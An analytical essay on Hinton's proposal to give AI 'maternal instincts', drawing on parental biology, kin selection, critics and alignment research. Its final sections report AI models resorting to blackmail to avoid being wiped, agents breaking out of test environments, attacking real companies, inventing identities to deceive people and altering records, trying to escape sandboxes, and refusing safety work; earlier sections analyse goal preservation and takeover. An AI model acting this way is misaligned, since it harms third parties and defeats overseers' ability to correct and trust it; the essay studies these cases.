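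Mice provide the clearest evidence that the baby doesn't decide what the adult does. Males that have never mated often kill pups. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* reports that males do this less often after losing the organ that detects certain scent signals, which suggests that a pup's scent helps provoke the attack. After a male has mated, he becomes less likely to attack as the birth approaches and more likely to look after pups, according to *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals*. Because their brains differ, one male kills the kind of pup that another keeps warm.

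Human mothers vary as well. *Limbic-visual attenuation to crying faces underlies neglectful mothering* compared mothers who neglected their children with mothers who did not. The neglectful mothers' brains responded less to pictures of crying faces, including in the amygdala, a region that reacts to threats and other emotionally important things. We can't tell from the scans whether the weak response caused the neglect. The paediatrician Lane Strathearn, who studied how the reward areas of mothers' brains respond to their own babies, told Popular Science (2008) that some of the mothers had to stop themselves from reaching out while they were in the scanner. He added that these pathways obviously "aren't in place in all mothers". If its mother lacks these pathways, a baby can cry louder but can't create them.

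### Why mothers respond, and where their interest in it ends

Mothers care for their babies because genes that led their ancestors to do so left more copies of themselves. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping a relative will tend to spread:

*rB* > *C*

Here *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* is the cost to the helper, both counted in surviving offspring. The relatedness *r* is the probability that the relative has inherited the same copy of a gene, which is 1/2 for parent and child and for full siblings. Biologists call this process kin selection, and it explains why a mother may go hungry to feed her own child but seldom to feed a stranger's.

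Kin selection also limits her care. Milk, food and time she gives one child are not available for another. In *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974), the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out that a mother and child will disagree about when she should stop providing for that child, because she is equally related to all her children, while each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling.

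Suppose a few more months of breastfeeding would give this child a benefit of 1 but cause its future full siblings a loss of *C*, because the mother would have them later or have fewer of them. The net gain is ½ × 1 − ½ × *C* for the mother's genes and 1 − ½ × *C* for the child's, since the child has all of its own genes but only an even chance of sharing any one of them with a sibling.

| Cost to future siblings (*C*) | Net gain for the mother's genes | Net gain for the child's genes |
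|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

At a cost of 1.5, the mother gains by stopping, but the child gains if she continues. The child gains from more care until the cost reaches 2. If the future siblings will have a different father, the child's relatedness to them is only 1/4, and that limit rises to 4.

These gains are in copies of genes. Neither mother nor child calculates them, and they don't measure how much a particular mother loves her child. But they predict quarrels around weaning, and young baboons and chimpanzees do throw tantrums when their mothers stop nursing them.

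Trivers expected the young to be at a disadvantage in these quarrels. They are smaller and less experienced than their mothers, who also have the milk. They can't take what they want by force, but they can exaggerate, for example by crying as if starving when they are only a little hungry. A mother who gave in every time would raise fewer children, so selection also favours mothers who ignore some of the crying. A baby has the most influence over its mother when giving in helps her pass on her genes.

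Before birth, the baby influences its mother more directly, through the placenta. Times Higher Education's *Murderous side of maternal instincts* calls the placenta a "parasitic organ" that directs the mother's resources to the foetus in spite of her. The biologist David Haig argued in 1993 that it does this partly with hormones that make her body less sensitive to insulin, which leaves more sugar in her blood for the foetus. Her body responds by producing more insulin. The placenta's influence is closer to control than crying is, because it bypasses the mother's decisions, as the fungus that infects carpenter ants bypasses the ant's. But it affects only a few things, such as her blood sugar, and it ends at birth.

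### Mothers who give up their babies

Trivers's argument implies that a mother's care should depend on her circumstances, since these determine how much she gives up to provide it. In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family*, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy (2001) collected evidence that it does. She was answering people who believed that mothers are devoted by instinct and that a woman who abandons her baby must be unnatural. She was also answering others, mainly historians and social scientists, who took the large number of babies abandoned in the past as proof that mother love is only a custom.

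Their favourite evidence came from eighteenth-century Paris. About 20,000 of the 21,000 babies born there in 1780 were fed by a woman other than their mother, usually a paid wet nurse in the countryside. Hrdy found that a baby's chances of survival rose almost in line with what its parents spent. For much of this period, only 10 to 20 per cent of babies abandoned at birth survived, compared with about 60 per cent of those whose parents paid for a full year of nursing and 80 per cent of those with a live-in nurse. She concluded that most of these mothers were saving on the cost of a child because their families needed their work, rather than trying to get rid of the child.

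At a Paris charity hospital, 24 per cent of the women who gave birth went on to abandon their babies at a foundling home across the street. In an experiment in 1831, reformers forced some of the poor mothers to stay with their babies and breastfeed them for eight days, and the share who abandoned them fell to 10 per cent. Nobody knows what became of the families afterwards. Hrdy explains the result by suggesting that two systems seem to guide a mother. One is her practical judgement of whether she can afford a child, and the other is her experience of holding and feeding it, which takes some days to have its full effect.

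The women were as poor after eight days as before, so the babies' influence must have been strong. But reformers with power over the mothers had to keep them near their babies, which the babies could not have done themselves. Even then, one mother in ten left her baby.

Whether a mother cares for her baby depends partly on how much help she has, as well as on contact with the baby. Tamarins are small South American monkeys that usually have twins, which together weigh about a fifth as much as their mother, so she relies on others to carry them. In one American colony, a mother had a 12 per cent chance of abandoning her young if she had older offspring to help her, and a 57 per cent chance if she had no help. Hrdy thinks humans evolved to need similar help, because a child takes some 10 to 13 million calories to raise and a foraging mother can't supply that alone. Among the Efé of Central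 Africa, babies have an average of 14 carers, and by 18 weeks they spend 60 per cent of the day with people other than their mother.

Hrdy still thinks maternal instinct is real, but in her view its biology includes responses that lead a mother to hold back as well as to care. Discover's *Maternal Instincts* describes how her dog Nyoka kept pushing the runt of a litter away, however often Hrdy put it back to feed. Hrdy saw this as another example of maternal instinct.

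Whether intelligence weakens a baby's influence on its mother matters for AI because a superintelligence might be able to reason its way around any concern that people had built into it. Abandonment is very rare among wild monkeys and apes, and Hrdy lists awareness of the future among the things that can lead a woman to give up her baby. But tamarins abandon their babies without thinking about the future, so a mother's need for help explains which mothers abandon their babies better than intelligence does. Intelligence does let people do something tamarins can't, because people who understand how holding a baby affects its mother can make sure that she doesn't hold it. In 1781, a visitor to a house north of Paris saw a day-old girl lying in a room far from her mother, waiting for a hired nurse to take her away.

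### Who decides

A baby greatly affects when its mother sleeps, but it has no say in where they live, what she feeds it, who looks after it or when she weans it. A mother who is determined to resist can leave her baby to cry, and some mothers have abandoned theirs. Most never do, because they want their babies to be well. Since a baby depends on that wish to get its way, it influences its mother but doesn't control her.

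A baby's cry influences its mother because she cares about the baby, and evolution gave mothers that care long before this baby was born. A fire alarm works in the same way. It can empty an office block of a thousand people, all of them more intelligent than the alarm, but nobody would say that it controls them. They leave because they don't want to burn, and if they stopped caring about that, they would ignore the alarm.

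Hinton could reply that it hardly matters whether we call a baby's influence control while its mother is devoted, because the baby gets nearly everything it needs. The distinction matters if she neglects the baby, because it can't dismiss her or change what she wants. Others have to step in, such as a grandmother, a neighbour or a court, and they can do so because they are about as capable as she is. People under a superintelligence might have nobody like that to turn to.

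So the mother and baby are not really an exception to the claim that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. If we move them to the cases without control in the earlier count, Laplace's rule lowers the probability that the next case involves control from 2/13 to 1/13. A baby has never been able to correct, stop or redirect its mother, yet most babies do well. This refutes the idea that a more intelligent and more powerful being must exploit or disregard a weaker one. It also supports Hinton's hope that power over people could be benevolent, though it gives no reason to think that people could keep such power in check.

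A mother's power over her child also ends. The child learns to talk, argue and earn a living, and the mother may come to depend on the child in old age. People would not grow up to match a superintelligence, so they would need it to keep caring about them for as long as it was in charge.

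## Could an AI be made to care for people as a mother does?

Unlike a baby, who can't make its mother care about it, the people who build an AI have some say in what it will care about. Hinton therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts" before it becomes more intelligent than people, so that it would look after them even when they could no longer stop it.

### How the exception became a proposal

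Ilya Sutskever had voiced much the same hope two years earlier. In July 2023 OpenAI made him co-leader of its Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to make superintelligent AI act in people's interests. He told TIME that the human baby proves this is possible, because parents care deeply about their children, and asked, "How does this imprinting work?" He expected that people would one day be unable to understand AI systems, and said that by then the imprinting would have to be strong enough that "they feel toward us the way we feel toward our babies".

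Hinton made his own proposal at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* quotes him as saying, "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants." He called this the only good outcome and added, as Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

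*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), published in December 2025, gives Hinton's fullest account of the proposal. He said he had held the view "just for a few months" and that other people had thought of it before him. BetaKit reports that in Toronto the following spring, he showed a slide about AI that wants people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential" and described the proposal as "the best I can do here, so far". At the Starmus festival in October 2026, he said that people should think of AIs as their mothers rather than their ridiculous assistants, according to Magdaleno.

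Hinton now seems less sure that this is the only answer, but he still seems convinced that people need one. That same month, he told *The Telegraph* that humanity would be "toast" unless AI cared about it, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

### Submission or care

Put together from these talks and interviews, his argument is roughly this:

1. People can't keep a much more intelligent AI submissive, because it will find ways round whatever they do.

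2. An AI that cared about people would not want to harm them, so nobody would need to outwit it.

3. It could rewrite its own code to stop caring, but it would not want to, because that would be bad for the people it cares about.

4. If some AIs turned against people anyway, the caring ones could restrain them.

Conclusion: developers should build care into AI now, while they still can.

Hinton's proposal is a plan for losing control safely, although he says that a baby controls its mother. He told Zhao that a much smarter AI will be able to take over if it wants to, so the real issue is how to make it not want to.

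For step 1, he compared an AI that talks its operators out of switching it off to Donald Trump on 6 January 2021, who persuaded other people to enter the Capitol without entering it himself. The comparison works for an AI that wants to escape. But some AIs might want to be submissive, and they would have no reason to try.

Yann LeCun has proposed building AI of this kind. In a LinkedIn reply to Hinton, he called the maternal proposal a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes his approach, "objective-driven AI", in which a system could act only to achieve the objectives people gave it, within fixed guardrails. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, the two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and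 empathy. There would also be many simple ones, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun thinks these guardrails would work in a machine as instincts do in animals.

In his design, the system predicts the state of the world after each action it might take. A separate module scores how bad each predicted state is, and the system chooses the actions that keep the total score low over the long run. The guardrails are part of this scoring, so the system itself tries to avoid breaking them.

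This is a good answer to step 1, because an AI that wants to obey has no more reason to get round its orders than a caring AI has to hurt people. Hinton would need some other objection to obedience. One is that an obedient AI is only as safe as whoever gives the orders. Another is that people often give orders they would regret, as King Midas did. A third, raised in a column from the Association for Psychological Science, is that greater intelligence may bring greater autonomy. The column asks whether anyone would want "robot Stepford Wives" that hold back their own aims and convince their owners of their obedience.

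Empathy is the harder guardrail to build. A programmer can define "near people" as a distance in metres, but joy is harder to define. LeCun's technical paper, quoted in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment*, suggests motivating empathy by making the system feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans. The system would have to recognise joy from faces and voices, and a planner optimising for this would look for the easiest way to produce those faces and voices. Hardwiring a drive makes it hard to remove, which helps only if the drive is the right one.

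### Would it choose to go on caring?

In support of step 3, Hinton said in Tenerife that a mother might wish she could sleep when her baby cries, but would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. He told Zhao that, for the same reason, most mothers would say no if asked whether they wanted to turn off their maternal instincts.

The reasoning applies to any agent that plans. Let *u* be the scale by which an AI rates outcomes now, and let *v* be a different scale that it could install in its place. Write *K* for what it expects to happen if it keeps *u*, and *R* for what it expects if it switches to *v*. It has to compare the two using *u*, because that is the scale it has when it decides. So it keeps its present values whenever

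*u*(*K*) > *u*(*R*).

This will usually be true, because an AI that had switched to *v* would spend its effort on whatever scores highly under *v*. The paperclip maker resists having its goal changed for the same reason. Hinton's hope therefore rests on an AI's resistance to goal changes, which is one of the standard reasons for worry, but he applies it to an AI whose goal is good.

Nothing in the inequality requires *u* to be a good goal, or even a good version of care. Suppose training has produced one of these four motives:

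| What the AI wants | What it might do with great power | Would it give up this motive? | Would it let people correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to live well by their own standards | Help them, and stop when they ask | No | Probably, since it may have misunderstood their standards |
| Nobody to be in distress | Sedate people or hide bad news from them | No | No, if it expects the correction to cause distress |
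| Everyone to live as long as possible | Keep people indoors | No | No, if it expects more people to die |
| People to say that they are happy | Train or pressure them to say so | No | No, if it expects fewer people to say so |

In ordinary use today, all four motives would probably look like kindness. If developers aimed for the first motive but produced the second, goal preservation will protect the second just as firmly as it would have protected the first. This is the most serious problem with the proposal, because Hinton relies on step 3 to make the care permanent.

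The first motive is safer because it allows the AI to be corrected. The mother and baby are a poor model for correction, because a baby can cry to show that something is wrong but can't change what its mother cares about. Developers would have to add a willingness to be corrected, which isn't part of the comparison.

Step 3 also doesn't cover the possibility that an AI could stop caring without choosing to. Harrison Dupré points out that many women struggle with their mental health after giving birth and don't feel an immediate connection with the baby. They don't choose this. Similarly, an AI that keeps learning could change in ways it didn't want or notice.

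People try to get rid of some of their own desires, such as a craving for cigarettes. A mother who didn't care about her baby would find its crying only irritating, and an AI that could edit itself might well remove a reflex of that kind. So the argument works only if developers instil the care itself, not just reflexes.

In Las Vegas, Hinton said only that "most of them" would not want to get rid of the instinct. Most may not be enough when the systems are powerful. If each of 100 systems independently had a 99 per cent chance of staying caring, the chance that they all stayed caring would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The plan therefore needs step 4.

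Hinton told Zhao that only other superintelligences could control a rogue one, and that "all the AI mothers will maybe keep control of the rogue AI mother". Sutskever made a similar point in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that if the first several very powerful systems cared about humanity, things could go well "at least for quite some time".

A head start and greater numbers would help. But Egan reports that Hinton himself, discussing cyberattacks at Ai4 in August 2026, said an attacker has to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every time. The same could be true if a rogue AI attacked people. Caring AIs that developers had all trained in the same way might also share a fault, and none of them would recognise it as something to restrain.

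### Bodies and mothers

Paul Thagard, a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist, doubts that a computer could have maternal instincts. *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) summarises his argument that these instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate caring, and simulated caring doesn't guarantee how it will behave when its incentives change.

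Thagard's objection is more convincing as a doubt about whether simulated care would last than as a claim about feelings. People would be safe with an AI that reliably acted as if it cared, whatever it felt. A human mother's body helps keep her caring on days when she would rather not, and she can't decide to have different hormones. An AI's care would consist of numbers in a file, which the AI or somebody else might change.

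Some researchers accept that care comes from having a vulnerable body and want to give AI something similar. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, propose artificial agents that can be weakened by damage and can fail permanently. Such an agent would need to keep itself going, so it would try to keep many future options open, a capacity the researchers call empowerment. Other agents affect those options, so it would benefit from keeping them capable too. Over time, it might come to treat reliable partners almost as part of itself.

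This may be a sensible way to build a robot that works alongside people, but it is a worrying way to build a superintelligence, because it deliberately gives the machine the drive to survive that Hinton fears it will develop anyway. The agent also starts to care about others because it depends on them, and a superintelligence might not depend on people for long. Hinton chose mothers because they care for babies who are of no practical use to them.

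The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes further than Thagard and denies that AI researchers are creating beings of any kind. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes his view that they are making "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of actual beings. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask whether a language model loves us. But a fictional character that can send emails and move money can still do harm, so developers would have to decide what kind of character it should be.

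Other critics object to the word "maternal". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes the proposal as giving AI "the qualities of traditional femininity". Boran calls the proposal sexist, though not necessarily intentionally, because it assumes that care is feminine and that women naturally sacrifice themselves. She describes an old pattern in which a patriarchal society builds something dangerous and then imagines that adding a woman will fix it. Harrison Dupré quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who wrote that men spent decades "selling an image of what a mother should be" and calling it science.

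Hinton would probably answer that he is criticising the same men. He told Zhao that the heads of technology companies picture AI as a very intelligent assistant, "probably female", and themselves as the *Star Trek* captain who says "make it so". He called the wish to keep AI subservient "a sort of classic male view of the world". But the mother he proposes in place of the assistant is also a woman who puts everyone else first.

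Hinton's proposal would lose almost nothing if he said "parent", as Sutskever did in 2023, since fathers and adoptive parents become devoted to children too. The objection to the word "instinct" matters more for AI, because anyone who thinks devotion switches on by itself at birth may expect to install it once and then leave it alone. Human mothers care more reliably when they have time with the baby and help from others. Hinton acknowledged at Ai4 that social pressure also plays a part, and an AI might need outside checks as well as good motives.

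### Living as the baby

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, thinks his comparison gives people the wrong role. The day after his Ai4 talk, she told CNN, "I think that's the wrong way to frame it." Egan reports that she wants "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency" and believes nobody should ever be asked to give up their dignity, or choose to, because a tool is powerful. On a panel with Hinton a year later, she again called AI a tool and said it can do both good and harm.

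If AI stays a tool, Li is right and people don't need a mother. But Hinton's argument is about systems that choose their own subgoals, which ordinary tools don't do, and Li doesn't explain how people would keep their agency alongside machines better than them at nearly everything. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, suggested at the same conference that people and AI should form collaborative relationships, but that leaves open what people could contribute. Li's objection is more useful as a standard for judging Hinton's plan than as a rebuttal, because an AI could keep everyone healthy and still take away their say in how they live.

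Mothers rightly overrule babies all the time, but overruling adults for their own good is paternalism. People accept some paternalism, such as seat-belt laws, partly because they can vote out the government that passed them. According to Boran, Hinton has said that "an assistant is someone you can fire" but "you can't fire your mother". He meant this as a point in the mother's favour, but for adults, losing control means being unable to dismiss whoever makes the important decisions.

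Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik to distinguish good care from bad. Gopnik holds that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to act independently, rather than aiming at a fixed result. Care in itself is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business too. To be ethical, it must also respect the other person's autonomy, remain accountable to them, and avoid dominating them. Political philosophers say that someone is dominated if another person could interfere in their life at will, even if that person never does. On this view, a slave with a kind master is dominated, and people would be too under a superintelligence that nobody could overrule, however loving it was.

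A caring AI might also weaken people by doing too much for them. Stuart Russell has warned that people could forget how to run their own civilisation and become, in a phrase Rousse quotes, "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse fears a deeper loss, because people learn what matters to them by putting vague concerns into words, committing themselves without knowing how things will turn out, and making and keeping promises. An AI that wrote their arguments, chose the best option and settled their arrangements would leave them few occasions to practise. Rousse calls this catering rather than caring. The argument is philosophical and doesn't rest on measurements, but a developer could check whether a system helps users do this work or does it for them.

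A mother's paternalism is temporary, because she is preparing her child to decide things without her, but a superintelligence's guardianship might have no natural end. Hinton partly answered this concern when he told Zhao that a mother still wants her disabled child to do the best they can, even if the child will never be as smart as she is.

This is a reasonable example of care that doesn't depend on the child catching up. But if a disabled adult's guardian makes bad decisions, a court can appoint another. People could ask for a similar safeguard, such as AIs that check one another on their behalf, but they would then have to trust those AIs. An AI mother could also leave people to run their own affairs, mistakes included, but the AI would decide whether to do so.

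### Whose baby?

Kin selection leads a mother to favour her own baby. If each company or government built an AI mother for its own customers or citizens, that AI could likewise favour them over everyone else. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton said at a conference in New York in May 2026 that competition between groups had left people loyal to their own side and willing to be "extremely nasty to the other tribe". He thought the race between AI companies would produce beings that are not nice to us.

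Caring about everyone would also not settle whose side an AI should take. Hinton told Zhao that aligning AI with human values is like drawing a line parallel to two lines that are at right angles, because people disagree about what is right. His example was bombing a city to kill one terrorist, which some people think is justified and others call a war crime. Hinton was talking about alignment, but the problem applies equally to care, since a mother can love two quarrelling children and still have to decide who gets the toy.

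Sutskever told Patel that developers should aim for AI that cares about all sentient life, which might be easier to build than AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient itself. He thinks humans feel empathy for animals because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself. LeCun has also noted that parental drives spill over to other species, so that people and many animals protect helpless or cute creatures they might otherwise eat. But this care is selective, since most people who adore kittens still eat chickens, and humans would need more than this from an AI.

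Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them. If there were a trillion and each counted the same as a person, the world's eight billion people would make up about 0.8 per cent of the beings the AI cared about. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one. He added that people might not like what a very powerful system did if it cared single-mindedly for sentient life. He thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, but he was not sure how to do it.

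Sutskever also considered giving every person their own AI, which would settle whom each AI should look after. The AI would earn money for its owner, argue for the owner's interests in politics and send back a short report, to which the owner would reply, "Great, keep it up." He thought this was precarious because the person would no longer be a participant. His solution was for people to become part AI through brain implants, though he said he didn't like it.

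### The missing method

Hinton said at Ai4 in 2025 that it was not clear to him how developers could technically make an AI that cares for people as a mother does. When asked that November whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really", and in May 2026 he said nobody was putting much effort into it. He would like to see "lots and lots of bets" on ways of making better beings, whereas companies now bet on bigger computers.

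His most concrete suggestion is to choose training data more carefully. He told Zhao that he would not teach a child to read using the diaries of serial killers, at least until the child had a strong moral sense, yet developers train language models on nearly everything they can get. He thinks better selection would make AI less dangerous but would not solve the whole problem.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) takes the comparison with a child further. It proposes presenting the training text in a chosen order, as if it were the model's own first-person experience, so that values become part of everything the model learns rather than a correction added at the end. The paper offers this as an idea to consider, not a worked-out solution. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a small experiment on something close to Sutskever's idea about empathy. Mirror neurons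 fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. The study looks for similar patterns in small artificial networks, using a simple cooperative game called Frog and Toad. It reports patterns that support both self-preservation and helping others, which is still some way from making an AI care about people more than about itself.

Researchers can't copy evolution's method for making mothers care, because nobody knows what it is. Sutskever told Patel that he can see how genes might make people like a smell, since the nose can detect the chemical. But people also care about their standing with others, which the brain has to work out from a great deal of evidence because no sense organ detects it. He had wondered whether genes create this concern by acting on a fixed place in the brain, but he gave up the idea because some people who lose half their brain in childhood still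 develop all the usual regions in the other half.

Evolution could rely partly on crude signals to make mothers care for their babies, because a small thing crying in a mother's arms was nearly always her baby. These signals can misfire harmlessly, as when someone buys a teddy bear. But a superintelligence that cared about whatever cried or had big eyes could satisfy itself with dolls instead of people.

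*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) is the most direct attempt at a method so far. Balogh argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so a "mother" network raises a "child" network in a tiny simulated world. People there get thirsty and ask for water, and the child has two time steps to bring it. The child can also earn a reward by working on a task of its own, which Balogh compares to playing a video game. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to swap it first.

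Balogh first proves that care has to come from outside the child's own task. If neither the child's goal nor the information it receives depends on what happens to the thirsty person, swapping the labels "harmful" and "harmless" does not change what the child learns. So Balogh fixes a scale of harm in advance, on which relief or no harm scores 1, a missed deadline 0.2 and poisoning 0. The mother steps in whenever the child is about to do harm, and the child learns to reproduce her judgements as a number *g*, from 0 to 1, for each action. *g* reflects later consequences. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, continuing the game harms nobody yet, but it scores only 0.2 because it leaves too little time to help safely.

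After the mother has gone, the child may take only actions for which

*g* ≥ ½,

or the least bad ones if none qualifies. Its own reward decides among those that are left. Balogh uses a veto because a large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. A penalty of 10 for letting someone go thirsty would stop the child from playing a game worth 5, but not one worth 50. With the veto in place, it doesn't matter how much the game is worth. Where an action affects several people, the one it would harm most decides its score, which is at least a definite answer to the question of whose baby counts.

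The method worked in the simulation. In an experiment that included speech, the protected networks produced no harmful speech in 270 speech episodes and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes altogether. When Balogh trained the mother mainly on what the child actually did, her error appeared to be about one in a million, but it was between 13 and 27 per cent when measured over everything the child could have done. Training her on the actions the child had not chosen removed the discrepancy. This was possible because the simulated world was small enough to list all those actions, which should worry anyone who hopes to use the method on a larger scale.

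Balogh's world has only 27 kinds of situation, its definition of harm is written by hand, and Balogh did not test a child more capable than its mother. The veto is also more like one of LeCun's guardrails than Hinton's maternal instinct, because it stops the child from doing harm whatever the child wants, as long as nobody tampers with it. In a separate analysis, Balogh lets the child switch off its mother during its upbringing, and calculates how small the reward for care must be, compared with the child's own reward, for the child to do this. But Balogh has no general result on whether a child that could remove its own veto would choose to keep it, so step 3 of Hinton's argument remains untested.

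## Do AI systems so far behave as the comparisons suggest?

Balogh's networks ran in a tiny simulated world. Commercial AI agents now work for hours at a time with access to email, software and sometimes the open internet, which makes their behaviour a messier but more realistic test. Each of Hinton's comparisons suggests behaviour that researchers can look for, though he didn't offer them as forecasts.

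| Comparison | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger cub | Systems become dangerous as they become more capable, even if earlier ones seemed friendly | More capable systems that behave better than weaker ones |
| Less intelligent species | Systems outwit the people who oversee them | Overseers who reliably notice and stop what a more capable system does |
| Mother and baby | Concern for people that developers train into a system holds in new situations | Good behaviour that disappears when the situation changes |

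### The blackmail experiment

When Hinton said in July 2025 that the tiger cub could already blackmail people, he was referring to an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers gave language models a fictional job reading and answering an organisation's emails. In one version, the model was told that its goal was to serve American interests. The emails showed that new leaders with other priorities were about to wipe the model, and that Kyle, the man in charge of the wipe, was having an affair. The model could threaten to expose him or let the wipe go ahead.

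VentureBeat reported that leading models from several companies chose blackmail at rates between 65 and 96 per cent when they faced both a conflict of goals and a threat of replacement. Some models' responses justified this with the subgoal argument. In an example from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the model's response describes blackmail as an ethical grey area, but the model goes ahead because it could no longer serve its goal if it were decommissioned.

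The people were fictional, and the researchers had put a strong goal, an imminent shutdown and a compromising secret into the same inbox. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point was to show policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people". We therefore can't use the rates to estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary office work. But the experiment does show that a model can resort to blackmail without anyone designing it to. This counts against LeCun's view, which Thompson reports in the Digital Watch transcript, that people would have to design bad intentions into these systems.

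Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in the safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations with users. When a model had to act on its own, it relied on what it had learned from its original training text, treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and doing what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

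This supports Hinton's view that the model learned blackmail from text. Hinton also said that the model worked out for itself that it needed to survive, but that is less clear. An AI that plans to save itself and an AI that imitates stories about such plans would write much the same reasoning, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two the model was doing.

Later Claude models did far better. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, though Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios, and Opus 4.5 scored zero on the whole set of tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed case, although two of the models often refused safety-related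 work.

A score of zero is strong evidence only against fairly high rates of misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tasks, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Passing all 300 therefore makes a rate above 1 per cent unlikely, but it is weak evidence against a rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day would misbehave a thousand times daily. These estimates also assume that the tests resemble the tasks the model does in use.

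### Agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents harmed real organisations. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Common Dreams reports that hundreds of agents were involved and that they hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hinton said that this sort of thing "used to be the domain of science fiction".

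Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of three of these incidents and a preliminary one of the fourth. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because its name was similar to the fictional target's. An unreleased research model checked whether the internet it had reached was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped at once when it realised its mistake, though in most reruns it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published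 malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic found two faults. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

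The finding of no concealment applies only to those four cases. AISI had found worse behaviour in its own security tests, where it had switched off the usual safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. Gökmen (2026) reports in *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing* that agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the ten were among 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, the agent invented several identities to persuade real people to accept malicious code. When somebody challenged it, it altered earlier records and considered adopting another identity. AISI said it had never before seen an AI deceive a real person so seriously without prompting, but found no evidence of real-world harm.

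One run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Henrys reports in *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities* that OpenAI acknowledged the agent had used the internet in ways its instructions forbade. OpenAI also disclosed that a testing company had mistakenly connected other OpenAI agents to the internet, much as had happened to Anthropic.

### Does the danger grow with the animal?

If AI were like a tiger, more capable models would be more dangerous. Some results for OpenAI's models fit this. AISI ran simulated security exercises to see whether models would attack outside targets by tampering with software that others rely on. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, though AISI ran fewer tests on it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 per cent, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. But Astra's rate fell substantially when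 researchers told it that anything not on the list of targets was off limits. Astra also set off about half as many of the more serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks.

In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, newer models mostly misbehaved less often than older ones. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also tested whether models given ordinary software tasks would try to get out of their closed environment. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 per cent, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

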